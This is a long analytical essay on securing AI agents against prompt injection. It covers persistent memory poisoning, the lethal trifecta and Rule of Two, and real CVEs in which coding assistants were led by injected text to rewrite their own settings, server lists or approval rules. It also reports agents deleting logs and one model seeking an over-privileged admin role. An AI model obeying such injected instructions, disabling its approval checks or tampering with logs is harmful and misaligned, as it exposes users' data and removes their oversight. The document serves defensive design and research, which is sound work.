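In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied how a hostile web page can lead to a harmful call in a later task. Their agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash or GLM-4.7-Flash. The agents could search the web, read pages and run commands, and they updated a long-term memory as they worked. The attacker could publish web pages but had no access to the model or its memory. The researchers first gave the agents tasks that led them to the hostile page, then gave them 20 unrelated tasks taken from a collection of realistic web queries. During these later tasks, they counted how often the agents carried out the attacker's instruction. Each result is an average of three runs.

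One type of memory was a database of 3,000 entries from which the agent retrieves those closest in meaning to the current task. An instruction the agent picked up while shopping would normally not be retrieved when the user asks about flights. The attackers got around this by wording the instruction to resemble many different topics. After 300 visits to hostile pages, the database contained about 240 copies of the instruction, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. When the agent retrieved 50 entries, about 23 were hostile.

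The attack was much less effective when the agent summarised its experience instead of storing it in full. It succeeded in about 77% of later tasks when the agent stored its history word for word, about 12% when it stored its own reflections, and between 3% and 15% when it distilled its experience into short lessons. Yang and colleagues do not consider distillation a valid defence, because some hostile instructions still became permanent rules. If later tasks were independent, a 12% chance in each would give the attack about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tasks. That figure may be too high, because the instruction could have survived fully in some runs and been lost in others.

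The researchers also tried three wordings of the agent's instructions meant to make it treat web content as data. The attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time. They say this is because text that enters memory comes back later from a source the agent trusts, so the warning about web pages no longer covers it.

The results show that a page can take this path, but they provide little evidence of how often one does. The researchers steered their agents to the hostile page, hundreds of times in the database test, and neither model was among the strongest of 2026.

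### Persistence in finished products

A third set of tests covered installable products. OpenClaw is an open-source framework that lets a language model operate a computer, and several Chinese companies offer their own versions. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran 205 attack tests on OpenClaw, with two models, and on five variants. They grouped the results by stage of the agent's work. In the stage called "state update", 47 of 74 attacks on Tencent's QClaw succeeded.

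Most of that number comes from attacks that don't involve persistence. The group combines attacks that leave something behind with attacks that list what is on the machine, collect files or read passwords. Of QClaw's 47 successes, 24 were listing attacks, which store nothing. The persistence tests alone, such as leaving a login key or a scheduled task on the machine, give different results.

| Product | "State update" group | Persistence tests alone |
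|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini | 18 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5 | 22 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| KimiClaw | 29 of 74 | 4 of 20 |
| ArkClaw | 29 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| QClaw | 47 of 74 | 5 of 20 |
| AutoClaw | 35 of 74 | 2 of 20 |
| MaxClaw | 16 of 74 | 0 of 20 |

(For AutoClaw, Wang and colleagues give 13 of 45, because that row of their results omits the listing attacks. Their own category figures add up to 35 of 74.)

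Across the seven set-ups, 14 of 140 persistence tests (10%) succeeded. Most tests seem to have put the dangerous request to the agent directly, so this figure is closer to a measure of how often agents comply with such requests than of how often injection works. The agents were much more willing to explore the machine than to make lasting changes to it. But the successful tests made changes to the machine itself, outside what anyone would consider the assistant's memory, so erasing the assistant's notes would not undo them.

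### What a single call can do

The most serious objection to relying on statelessness is that some attacks can succeed in a single session. A stateless payment tool can still use the user's own login to send money to the wrong account. OpenAI warns companies in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) that a valid credential doesn't by itself establish which actions are authorized.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the best-known account of such attacks. The trifecta is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An assistant with all three can read an attacker's instruction, look up a secret and send it out within a minute. Willison's example is a server that connected assistants to the code-hosting site GitHub. An assistant using it could read public issue reports, which anyone can file, then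 read the user's private code and publish it in a proposed change. The secret passes through the conversation, so the theft works even if no tool stores anything for later.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such leaks between 2023 and mid-2025. Vendors usually fixed them by closing the route by which data could leave, which limits *d*, the direct effect. He adds that no vendor can do this for users who combine tools from different sources themselves, and that these users' only safe course is to avoid having all three at once.

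The trifecta covers only the theft of data, as Willison later acknowledged. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the idea to other harms. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

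If a task needs all three without a new session, the agent should not act autonomously. At a minimum, a person or some other reliable check should supervise it. Meta's example is an assistant that manages a mailbox. Its designer can remove A by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, remove B by running it in a test environment without real mail, or restrict C by having a person approve each message to anyone outside a list of trusted recipients.

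Willison liked the rule but objected to the label "safe" on each pair of properties in Meta's diagram, because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without B can only change things that don't matter much. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk". With B defined this broadly, applying the rule mostly means deciding which systems are sensitive, and the rule gives little help with that. Meta calls the rule a supplement to least privilege and notes that designs that satisfy it can still fail, for instance when a user blindly confirms a warning.

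The Rule of Two and statelessness depend on each other more than their usual presentation suggests. The rule counts properties per session and treats a fresh context window as a new session. Suppose an assistant researches boilers on the open web in the morning and can save notes, but has no access to private data. That session has A and C. In the afternoon it answers the user's mail, reading only messages from trusted senders, so that session has B and C. Each session complies. But if a hostile page made the assistant save a note in the morning and the harness loads that note in the afternoon, the afternoon session contains the attacker's text, private data, and a way to send that data out. A careful designer could count the saved note as untrustworthy input, provided the harness records where each note came from, but a stateless assistant has no notes to track.

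The calculation with 100 sessions leaves out this effect because it counts every compromised session as equally bad. Yang and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant that picks up a hostile instruction while searching the literature and acts on it in a later session, when a doctor asks for a summary of a patient's record. The first session contained little worth stealing, but because the instruction persisted, the attacker could wait for a session that contained more valuable data.

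### How influence returns without stored notes

Stateless tools don't protect the rest of a session once hostile text has entered it, because the text stays in the model's context for every later call. If a session has 50 calls and the text is equally likely to arrive with any of them, an average of 24.5 calls follow it. The attacker has to start again only when the harness discards the conversation, so stateless tools give little protection to an assistant that works in one unbroken session for days.

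Some assistants never fully discard their history. They keep a sliding window, a fixed length of recent text from which the oldest drops out as new text comes in. Yang and colleagues tested this arrangement with three visits to the hostile page followed by 20 unrelated tasks. Ordinary injections disappeared as the window filled up, which is consistent with the argument for statelessness, since nothing renewed the attacker's influence. Their own version was still present after every task because it made the agent reread the attacker's page as it worked, which kept putting the text back into the window. No designer could erase the copy on the attacker's server, but the link to it was in the window, and a harness that emptied the window between tasks would have removed that link.

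A fetch tool can also carry state in the other direction. The attacker's server can record the data in a requested address and use it to adapt the page it returns next time. The fetch tool then fails the strict test with two identical copies of the system, because its result depends on what an earlier call sent out. No change to the tool's code can prevent this. The designer would have to limit which sites the tool can reach or stop the model from composing addresses. Meta recommends the second option for an assistant that books travel.

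A user can also carry an attacker's instructions into a new session, for example by pasting in yesterday's summary. But the attack then depends on the user taking a step that no tool performs automatically, and on the instructions surviving in a summary that a person has probably read.

### Slow attacks and the need for history

Statelessness also has a security drawback. A tool that keeps no record of past calls can't detect an attack that is visible only as a pattern across many calls. An attacker might have an assistant send out a card number one digit at a time, in sixteen harmless-looking messages. A payment tool with a limit of £50 per call will pay out £5,000 if someone calls it a hundred times.

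The usual reply is that the harness can keep the history. Every call passes through it, so it can write a log and count the messages and the money spent without giving the model any tool for changing the log or the counts. If an agent can edit the log, the log stops being reliable evidence once somebody manipulates the agent. Tests of the OpenClaw family indicate why this matters. AutoClaw deleted log files when instructed to in a test, and Wang and colleagues also report successful log tampering in ArkClaw and QClaw.

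A harness that refuses the eleventh payment because of the first ten technically breaks statelessness, since the result of a call now depends on earlier calls. The exception seems reasonable as long as the record of past payments can only remove permissions. An attacker who manipulates ten payments then gains no power over the eleventh. The worst they can do through the record is use up the day's allowance so that the user's own payment fails, which is a nuisance but easy to notice and reset.

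Logs are riskier than counters because each entry includes the text of a call's arguments, which an attacker may have written. If the assistant can read its own log, a sentence from a hostile page can reach it again there, just as it would from a saved note. That text can also mislead a second model that a company uses to review the log for suspicious behaviour. A harness can lower this risk by passing on only counts, times and tool names, but the reviewer then can't read the sixteen messages.

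## What counts as system configuration

Under the second principle, an assistant has no tool that changes the configuration of the system it runs on. This clearly rules out the settings tool in the boiler example, but a tool for writing ordinary files is harder to judge. Some files contain settings, and writing to one of them can switch off an approval prompt just as the settings tool can. A designer therefore needs a way to recognise configuration wherever it is stored.

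### A definition by function

Data is configuration if writing it can change what the system will later run, permit, connect to or trust. A scheduled task determines what will run, and an approval rule determines what the harness permits. A server's address determines where the assistant connects, and a list of known senders determines whose mail it trusts. Whether data is configuration depends on which programs read it and what they do with it, so the same sentence can be harmless in a letter but configuration in a file that the harness loads at start-up.

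The word "can" matters because an attacker chooses the value. A setting that names a program is configuration if another value would make the system run something else, even if the current value is sensible on every computer in an office. A tester can adapt the two-copy test for statelessness by changing a value in one copy and comparing what each copy runs or permits. A difference proves that the data is configuration, but finding none proves little unless the tester has tried every possible value.

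Developers often define configuration by file name or folder instead, because a harness can easily check a name. The recent history of Roo Code, a coding assistant in the VS Code editor, shows the weakness of this approach.

### The PHP setting in Roo Code

Roo Code lets users approve all file writes in advance, an option that is off by default. CVE's *Roo Code allows Potential Remote Code Execution via .vscode/settings.json* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, describes how, when the option was on, an attacker who could get text to the assistant could make it write to VS Code's settings files. One setting there specifies the program that the editor uses to check PHP code. The editor runs whatever program is specified, so an attacker who controlled the setting could choose what the editor ran. Yet the setting looks like an ordinary preference, which a user might change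 because PHP is in an unusual place on their computer.

The flaw, CVE-2025-53536, has a high severity score, 8.1 out of 10, because a successful attacker could have run any code. An attack required a successful injection and a user who had turned on automatic approval. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw a day after publication.

Roo Code (2025) fixed the flaw by adding the editor's settings folder, `.vscode`, to a list of protected files. Automatic approval covers files on this list only if the user opts in separately. The developers had created this opt-in for an earlier flaw, described in OSV's *CVE-2025-53098* (2025), which was published ten days before. That flaw involved a file that lists a project's MCP servers and can include commands to run. The earlier fix protected everything in Roo Code's own folder, `.roo`, but not the `.vscode`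 folder next to it.

Protecting the editor's folder was not enough either. In September 2025, NVD's *CVE-2025-58372 Detail* reported that VS Code also reads settings and tasks from workspace files, whose names end in `.code-workspace`. Roo Code had not protected these files in the same way, and tasks that an attacker added to one could run automatically when the user reopened the workspace. The three reports appeared within ten weeks. Each fix covered only specific files, but the editor's developers, not Roo Code's, decide which files the editor acts on.

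A list of file names can also protect too much. The file that contains the path to PHP can also contain the editor's colour theme, so a harness that guards the whole file restricts changes to the theme as strictly as changes to the path.

### Hardy's compiler

Programmers met the same difficulty long before AI assistants existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example. A company that rented out computer time kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler could write anywhere in SYSX because it saved usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user, who had no permission to change the company's billing file, gave that file's name. The file was also in SYSX, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

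Hardy considered having the compiler check file names but found no good rule. Refusing all of SYSX would block people with legitimate access to the directory. Refusing only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. He also pointed out that the code was correct when written and became wrong when the company gave the compiler write access to the directory. A file-writing tool can similarly become dangerous, with no change to its code, when a user installs an editor extension that takes a command from a project file.

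Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own standing permission, with no way to specify which one a particular write should use. He proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant access to it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, which is possible only if the user already has that capability.

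An assistant's harness may need to write its own settings when the user changes them in a menu, and it also writes files when the model calls a tool. If the file-writing tool has a capability only for the user's documents, a manipulated call can't reach the harness's settings. However, a capability for a whole project folder would not have prevented the Roo Code flaws, because the dangerous files were inside the project, so someone still has to decide which files in the folder are configuration.

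### An access matrix for an assistant

Computer scientists use a table called an access matrix to describe who may do what. It has a row for each subject (a user or program that acts) and a column for each object, and each cell lists the subject's rights over that object. In the example below, *send* is the right to send mail without approval, and *ask* is the right to send it after the user approves the message.

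| | Web pages | Documents | Outgoing mail | Permissions file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | fetch | read, write | send | read, write |
| Assistant | fetch | read, write | ask | read |

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, built a formal model from such tables by adding commands that change them. A command first tests whether certain rights are present. If they are, it carries out a fixed series of steps, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. In one of their examples, a process called Sam creates a file called Data and thereby becomes its owner. Sam then lets another process, Joe, read the file, using this command:

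```
command CONFER_read(owner, friend, file)
  if own in (owner, file)
  then enter read into (friend, file)
```

Now suppose that the designer gives the assistant the right to write to the permissions file. The harness fills in the table from that file, so editing the file has the same effect as a command:

```
command EDIT_r(editor, subject, object)
  if write in (editor, permissions file)
  then enter r into (subject, object)
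```

Here *r* can be any right. (This is shorthand, since a command in the model can't refer to a particular file by name.) A single manipulated write can now put *send* in the assistant's cell for outgoing mail. Sam can share only the files that Sam owns, but anyone who can write to the permissions file, the last column, can grant every right over every object, as if they owned them all.

### Whether a right can leak

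In this model, a command leaks a right if it can enter the right in a cell that did not already contain it. A system is safe for a right, starting from a given table, if no sequence of commands can leak it. Harrison and colleagues stress that leaks aren't necessarily bad, since people share files on purpose. To check whether an attacker could gain a right, you first remove from the table any trusted subjects who could grant it but won't. For the assistant, that means removing the user and asking whether *send* could still appear in the assistant's row.

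A right that exists only briefly also counts as a leak. Suppose a manipulated call turns off approval for messages, a second sends a message, and a third turns approval back on. The settings end up as they began, so comparing them before and after the session would not reveal the change.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every system and every starting table. Their proof constructs a protection system that simulates a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, which owns the subject for the next cell. The symbol in a cell and the machine's current state become rights that a subject has over itself. The system's commands change these rights as the machine would change its tape. One particular right can leak if and only if the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm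 can predict that for all machines.

An algorithm can decide safety for some restricted systems, such as those in which every command performs only one step. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found an error in the original analysis of how hard this case is and supplied a corrected proof. The restriction isn't very realistic, since a single command can't both create a file and make someone its owner. If commands may have several steps but can't create anything, safety is also decidable, though the computation will probably take far too long for large tables. *Foundational Results*, a chapter in a computer security textbook, cites a system by Jones, Lipton and Snyder, also from 1976, in which the time to decide safety grows only in proportion to the system's size.

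For an assistant, the solution is much simpler. If no command can enter a right in the table, the right can't leak, no matter how many commands run or in what order. In the example, if the user is removed and the permissions file is read-only, the assistant can fetch pages, edit documents and propose messages, but none of these actions enters *send* anywhere in the table. This is the best formal argument for withholding tools that change configuration, because the designer only has to read through a short list of commands once, instead of trying to answer a question that may have no computable answer.

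The argument fails if the list is incomplete. In Roo Code, writing the PHP setting changed what the editor would run, so the write tool was in effect a command that added a right. A designer modelling Roo Code would naturally have missed this by treating a file write only as a change to the file's contents, which the access matrix leaves out. The designer can't find this mistake using the formal model. Avoiding it requires knowing which programs read each file, as the functional definition demands.

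Inspecting the tool's own code isn't enough either. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu et al., 2026) discusses a tool that writes any text to any path. Writing a test file in the project is fine, but writing to `.bashrc`, a file of commands that a shell runs when it starts, probably isn't. The path is unknown until the model calls the tool, so an analysis of the code beforehand has to assume the worst and reject the tool. The paper proposes checking the path at the moment of writing, inside a sandbox around that one operation. Whether a tool counts as configuration-changing therefore depends on where it can write, which its name and description can't settle.

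### A tamperproof check

The rules that limit an assistant are only useful if something enforces them. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, set out the requirements for an enforcement mechanism. Anderson was worried that users with legitimate access to a shared computer might modify the operating system to bypass or suspend its controls. He wanted the mechanism to compare every access to a program or data with a list of authorised accesses. It had to be tamperproof and small enough for people to analyse and test completely, and the system had to invoke it every time.

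In an assistant, the harness code that checks each tool call against the permission rules plays this role. Anderson thought it obvious that the check must be tamperproof, since security is impossible if an attacker can alter it. But protecting only the code would achieve little, because an attacker could rewrite the rules instead. The rules must therefore be protected too, along with any other data that affects the check, such as a setting that specifies where the harness finds the rules.

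The PHP setting also bypassed the requirement that the check always run. The harness could check the write to the settings file, but allowed it because the user had approved all writes in advance. The editor then ran the program itself, without a tool call for the harness to check. Scheduled tasks and start-up files have the same effect, since one approved write can lead to any number of later actions that never pass through the harness.

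The size requirement is the hardest to meet. Anderson considered GCOS III, an operating system of his day with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too large for complete testing. An editor with extensions is even harder to test completely, because each extension can add its own settings and may interpret existing files in new ways. This is a good reason to list the few places where an assistant may write, instead of trying to list all the places where it may not.

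### From colour theme to start-up file

The functional definition sorts the following eight items, which run roughly from the least to the most useful to an attacker.

| Item | What a write can change | Configuration? |
|---|---|---|
| Colour theme | how the screen looks | no |
| Time zone | when scheduled tasks run | only if permissions depend on the time |
| Thermostat set point | the temperature, within fixed limits | no |
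| Home automation rule | what devices do later, without a tool call | yes |
| Instruction file read at start-up | what the model treats as instructions | yes |
| List of tool servers | what the assistant connects to, and sometimes what it runs | yes |
| Permission rules | what the harness allows | yes |
| Operating-system start-up file | what runs outside the harness | yes |

Choosing a theme from a fixed menu is harmless. If the choice makes the program download and install a package, it determines what will run, so it is configuration. A wrong time zone usually only makes the heating come on an hour early. But if the harness requires approval for payments outside office hours, the time zone is also configuration, because changing it changes which payments need approval.

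Data can be dangerous without being configuration. Setting the thermostat to 5°C during a winter holiday might burst the pipes, and the setting stays until someone changes it. But the control program still does the same job within the same limits, and the attacker has gained no new ability. The harm comes directly from the call, so the designer should restrict the call itself, perhaps by setting a minimum temperature or asking for approval. An automation rule is different because it combines a trigger with an action, such as unlocking the front door whenever the porch light comes on. With one call, an attacker can arrange for the door to unlock every evening. Home Assistant, an open-source home automation system, withholds administrative tools from its assistant altogether.

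A new entry in the list of tool servers gives the assistant more tools and gives the model their descriptions to read. In Roo Code, adding an entry could also run a command immediately. The last two rows differ in whether the harness can still intervene. If the permission rules are altered, calls still pass through the harness, which can log them or enforce limits that the rules don't control. A program launched from an operating-system start-up file runs outside the harness and may keep running after the user uninstalls the assistant.

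The principle applies only to the system the assistant runs on. Without that limit, all source code would count as configuration, because nearly everything a coding assistant writes is meant to run later, and the principle would forbid the assistant's whole job. Code for a customer's website determines what the customer's server will run, and developers can review it before it gets there. The same code becomes configuration of the assistant's own system if something on the user's computer runs it automatically, outside the sandbox and without a further check. Build scripts and tests often run this way. Forbidding the assistant to write any of them would make it much less useful, so for coding assistants the definition helps more with identifying the risk than with deciding what to do about it. Some coding assistants could even change their own settings through the same tool they used to write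 code.

### Memory and instruction files

An assistant's saved notes and its instruction file are stored as ordinary text, but the harness shows them to the model, often at the start of every session. Whether they count as configuration is the most debatable question the definition raises.

One reason to treat instructions and permission rules separately is that a model may ignore an instruction, whereas code enforces a permission rule. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides a harness into eight components and separates persistent instructions and memory from the permission model for this reason. Suppose a hostile page gets the assistant to add a line to its instruction file telling it to copy all mail to a stranger. The model may not comply, but even if it does, the approval prompt for outgoing mail still appears. If the page instead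 gets the assistant to remove the approval requirement from the permission rules, the prompt no longer appears.

The argument for including instruction files rests on the word "trust" in the definition. Once a hostile sentence is in the instruction file, a warning to distrust web pages no longer covers it, because the model receives it as guidance from the user or developer. Writing to the file has changed which text the system trusts, so the file is configuration, though of a weaker kind than a permission rule. Gertler and colleagues also warn about combinations of small changes. In their example, an agent edits a test so that it accepts incomplete work, then gives a new tool write access, and finally disables the approval that governed the tool. The user may not be able to tell from any single step how much control they have lost. The first step might not even look like a configuration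 change, although it alters how the system will evaluate the agent's later work.

Saved notes may or may not count as system configuration, depending on how the harness presents them. If it loads them as the user's standing wishes, they work like an instruction file, as the stored preferences did in the tests by Xu and colleagues. If it returns notes only when the model searches for them, and labels each with its source, they are closer to ordinary documents. The label doesn't guarantee that the model will treat them as ordinary documents, so a cautious designer would still distrust any note that a stranger's text could have influenced.

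Both principles apply to saved notes, but their remedies differ. The harness can delete notes after each session to stop them from carrying influence into the next, or protect them as configuration by letting only the user write them, in which case it can keep them indefinitely. An instruction file that the user edits by hand and the assistant can only read satisfies both principles, because no tool call has written any part of it. The assistant can still suggest a new line for the file, but then the user has to notice if the suggestion came from a hostile page.

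## Why an assistant should not be able to change configuration

Most tools limit the harm of a manipulated call simply by what they do. A message tool can send a message to the wrong person, and a payment tool can pay the wrong account. A tool that changes configuration has no such limit, because it can alter the rules for all the others. The argument against giving an assistant such a tool has three steps:

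1. The harness reads the limits on an assistant from configuration, including which calls need approval and which servers it may connect to.
2. A manipulated call that writes configuration can therefore remove those limits.
3. Without them, the assistant can do anything its host allows, where the host is the computer and user account it runs under.

The possible harm of such a call thus depends on the host, whatever purpose the designer had in mind for the tool.

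Let *A*(*c*) be the set of actions that a manipulated assistant can take without anyone's approval under configuration *c*. If nothing can change *c*, the worst outcome is the worst action in *A*(*c*). If a tool can write any configuration in a set *R*, the attacker chooses one, and the worst outcome is the worst action in any *A*(*c*′) with *c*′ in *R*. A tool that only picks a colour theme adds no risk, because *A* is the same for every theme. But if a tool can rewrite the permission rules, *R* includes a configuration that requires no approval for anything, and the attacker can choose it however many of the other configurations are harmless.

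The first step has exceptions. A bank can cap daily payments and an operating system can deny access to other people's files, regardless of the harness's settings. A developer can also write a limit into the harness's code, where a settings tool can't change it, although a file-writing tool might. But an assistant's folders, tools and approval rules differ from user to user, so harnesses usually keep them in settings files.

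*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and elsewhere, draws a similar conclusion from operating systems. It treats the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. It also includes the policy among the parts that an attacker must not be able to alter.

The paper applies these requirements to a model's own errors as well as to attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the company asking Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automated check stopped it. Anthropic mentions no attacker in this case.

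### The settings tool in the boiler example

Suppose the assistant in the boiler example needs approval to send messages. The hidden paragraph on the hostile page contains an instruction to email the date of the trip to Spain to a stranger. When the assistant tries to send it, the harness prompts the user to approve an email to an unknown address. The user only wanted to know about a boiler service, so there is a reasonable chance they will refuse.

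If the assistant also has the settings tool, instructions on the page can direct it to turn off approval for messages first. The harness makes the change because the settings tool allows it, then sends the email without asking the user. The message tool works as before, but the user no longer has a chance to stop the email.

The attacker gains more if the tool can also edit the list of tool servers, because a new entry can run a program with the user's permissions. Once running, that program can read saved passwords or delete photographs without further output from the model. The designer may have added the settings tool only so that people wouldn't have to use the menus.

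How much damage an attacker can do by changing the configuration depends on where the assistant runs. On a family laptop, the attacker could reach years of private documents. If the assistant runs in a disposable container with no private files and little network access, the same change gives the attacker much less.

A configuration change also lasts into later sessions, and more reliably than a hostile note does, because the harness applies an altered permission rule every time.

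### Flaws in four coding assistants

The best-documented examples come from coding assistants, which write files constantly. Security researcher Johann Rehberger described three of the flaws below on his blog, Embrace The Red, in *GitHub Copilot*, *Amp Code* and *AWS Kiro*. Kiro is a code editor from AWS, Amazon's cloud division. SecurityWeek's *Several Vulnerabilities Patched in AI Code Editor Cursor* covers a flaw that Aim Labs found. *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) describes a second Kiro flaw, which Fishbein found at the security firm Intezer with Eran Segal of Kodem Security.

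| Product | What the assistant could write | What it governed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, 2025 (CVE-2025-53773) | the project's settings file | whether actions needed the user's confirmation | Microsoft's August 2025 security update |
| Cursor, 2025 (CVE-2025-54135) | a new list of tool servers | which servers the editor started, and with what commands | version 1.3, in 2025 |
| Amp, 2025 | the user's editor settings | which commands ran without approval, and which tool servers started | an update within days of the report in July 2025 |
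| AWS Kiro, 2025 | the project's settings file and the list of tool servers | the same two things as in Amp | version 0.1.42, on 1 August 2025, which added an approval prompt in one mode only |
| AWS Kiro, 2026 | the user's list of tool servers | which servers Kiro started, and with what commands | an update that AWS announced to the researchers on 3 April 2026, requiring approval in every mode |

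Most of these products had no settings tool. In all five cases, a general tool for writing files was enough. Kiro had tools for managing servers, but the attack wrote to the file directly. OpenClaw is an exception because it had a tool built for changing its configuration. A designer who checked the list of tools for one named "settings" would therefore have missed nearly all of these flaws.

Moving the settings elsewhere helps only if the assistant's file-writing tool can't reach the new location. Copilot's settings were in the project folder, where it could write without approval. Amp's were in the user's private folder. Embrace The Red considers that a good choice in general, since most coding agents can write only inside the project, but Amp could also write outside it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) classifies the Amp flaw as a failure of tamper resistance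 and recommends making such files immutable, so that the agent can't modify them.

Kiro's history shows how a partial fix can fail. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) states that version 0.1.42 asks for confirmation before these writes in Supervised mode. But Kiro ran in Autopilot mode by default. According to The Hacker News' *AWS Kiro Flaw Let a Poisoned Web Page Rewrite Its Config* (2026), Autopilot still wrote to the server list without asking, and Intezer's attack used that mode. Intezer reported the flaw in February 2026, more than six months after the first fix. AWS has since made the list a protected path, which requires approval in both modes. Its documentation now describes Supervised mode as "a code review workflow, not a security control".

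Some accounts identify the 2026 flaw as CVE-2026-10591, but that number belongs to a related flaw reported by another firm, Cymulate. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) credits Cymulate and gives the example of a file of tasks that could run automatically when a user opened a folder. Fishbein says that Amazon decided not to issue a number for Intezer's finding, and The Hacker News found none in the US vulnerability database as of 21 July 2026. The two flaws are easy to confuse because AWS's notice refers broadly to writes to "execution-sensitive paths", which could include the server list, and because the fixes came in similar versions of Kiro. Version 0.11 fixed Cymulate's flaw, and Intezer confirmed that the flaw it found was fixed in 0.11.130.

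AWS and Rehberger also disagreed about how exposed users were in 2025. AWS said an attacker needed local access to the system to inject instructions, whereas Rehberger said a remote attacker only had to control data that Kiro processed. The Intezer attack supports Rehberger's view because its instructions came from a web page, although it targeted a later version of Kiro.

Researchers demonstrated these attacks, which shows that they were possible but not how often criminals used them. Intezer reported no real attacks on Kiro users. Its attack worked within one or two attempts, but in the published demonstration the user told Kiro to fetch the page and follow the instructions on it. A model is more likely to comply after that request than after a request to summarize the page, though Fishbein considers a summary request enough for the attack to work. The flaws seem to be common. The Hacker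 News mentions a December 2025 collection of more than 30 in AI coding tools, though the collection also includes ways of stealing data.

### Whether approval prompts are enough

Rehberger recommends a milder rule than immutability, which is that an assistant may modify critical files if the developer explicitly agrees. An approval prompt for every configuration change would seem to achieve this, and it would preserve the assistant's useful ability to make such changes.

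An approval prompt works only if the assistant waits for the user's answer before making the change. Kiro sometimes notified the user that the server configuration had changed and asked for approval, but Fishbein found that it reloaded the configuration whatever the user answered. The user had approved only the fetching of a web page. According to Aim Labs, Cursor similarly saved suggested changes to the server list and acted on them before the user could accept or reject them.

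An approval can also apply to content the user never saw. SecurityWeek describes another Cursor flaw, CVE-2025-54136, that let an attacker replace the contents of a server configuration after the user had approved it, without a new warning. The attacker needed write access to the project's shared code or to the user's files. Preventing the assistant from changing configuration may not stop such an attack, because a configuration file can arrive with a colleague's changes without any tool call on the user's machine.

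Developers can fix flaws like these, but even a prompt that works perfectly depends on the person who reads it. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding assistant, approve 97% of permission prompts, though this alone is weak evidence because most of the commands are probably harmless.

In a more informative controlled experiment from the same article, a research firm had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

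There are reasons to treat the 13.6% with caution. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than on their own computers. Anthropic also published the experiment to explain why it was making the automated check the default. But even if real users refused dangerous requests several times as often, they would still approve many of them.

The experiment also indicates why an attacker would want to change the configuration first. Suppose a user refuses each dangerous request with probability 13.6%, independently of the others. An attack that needs ten separate approvals gets all of them with probability 0.864^10, or about 23%. If the attacker can instead ask once to turn off approval, the chance that the user agrees is about 86%, and the user never sees the ten requests.

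Independent surveys suggest that weak scrutiny is common, although they rely on self-reports. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

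*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, including running destructive commands and changing production configuration. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, the figure was still 61%. Awareness of the risks didn't seem to help either, since the figure was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who knew of none. This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but it doesn't prove that awareness makes people careless.

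*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people without a software background. Each supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group set standing rules in advance for categories such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". The group's 35 members set four rules each and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They faced 245 excessive actions, of which 148 (about 60%) went ahead, 133 of them after a person's approval. People who decided on each action individually blocked 20 percentage points more, which implies that they still let through roughly 40%.

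Even an attentive user may not be able to tell what a request will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a prompt may show a routine-looking command to run a set-up script without showing what the script does. Similarly, a user who saw the change to the PHP setting in Roo Code might have thought it was only a file path.

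However, some evidence suggests that users do review requests carefully. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully than other requests, and one interviewee refused to let an agent change any settings. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which show what a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve changes to production configuration without close review.

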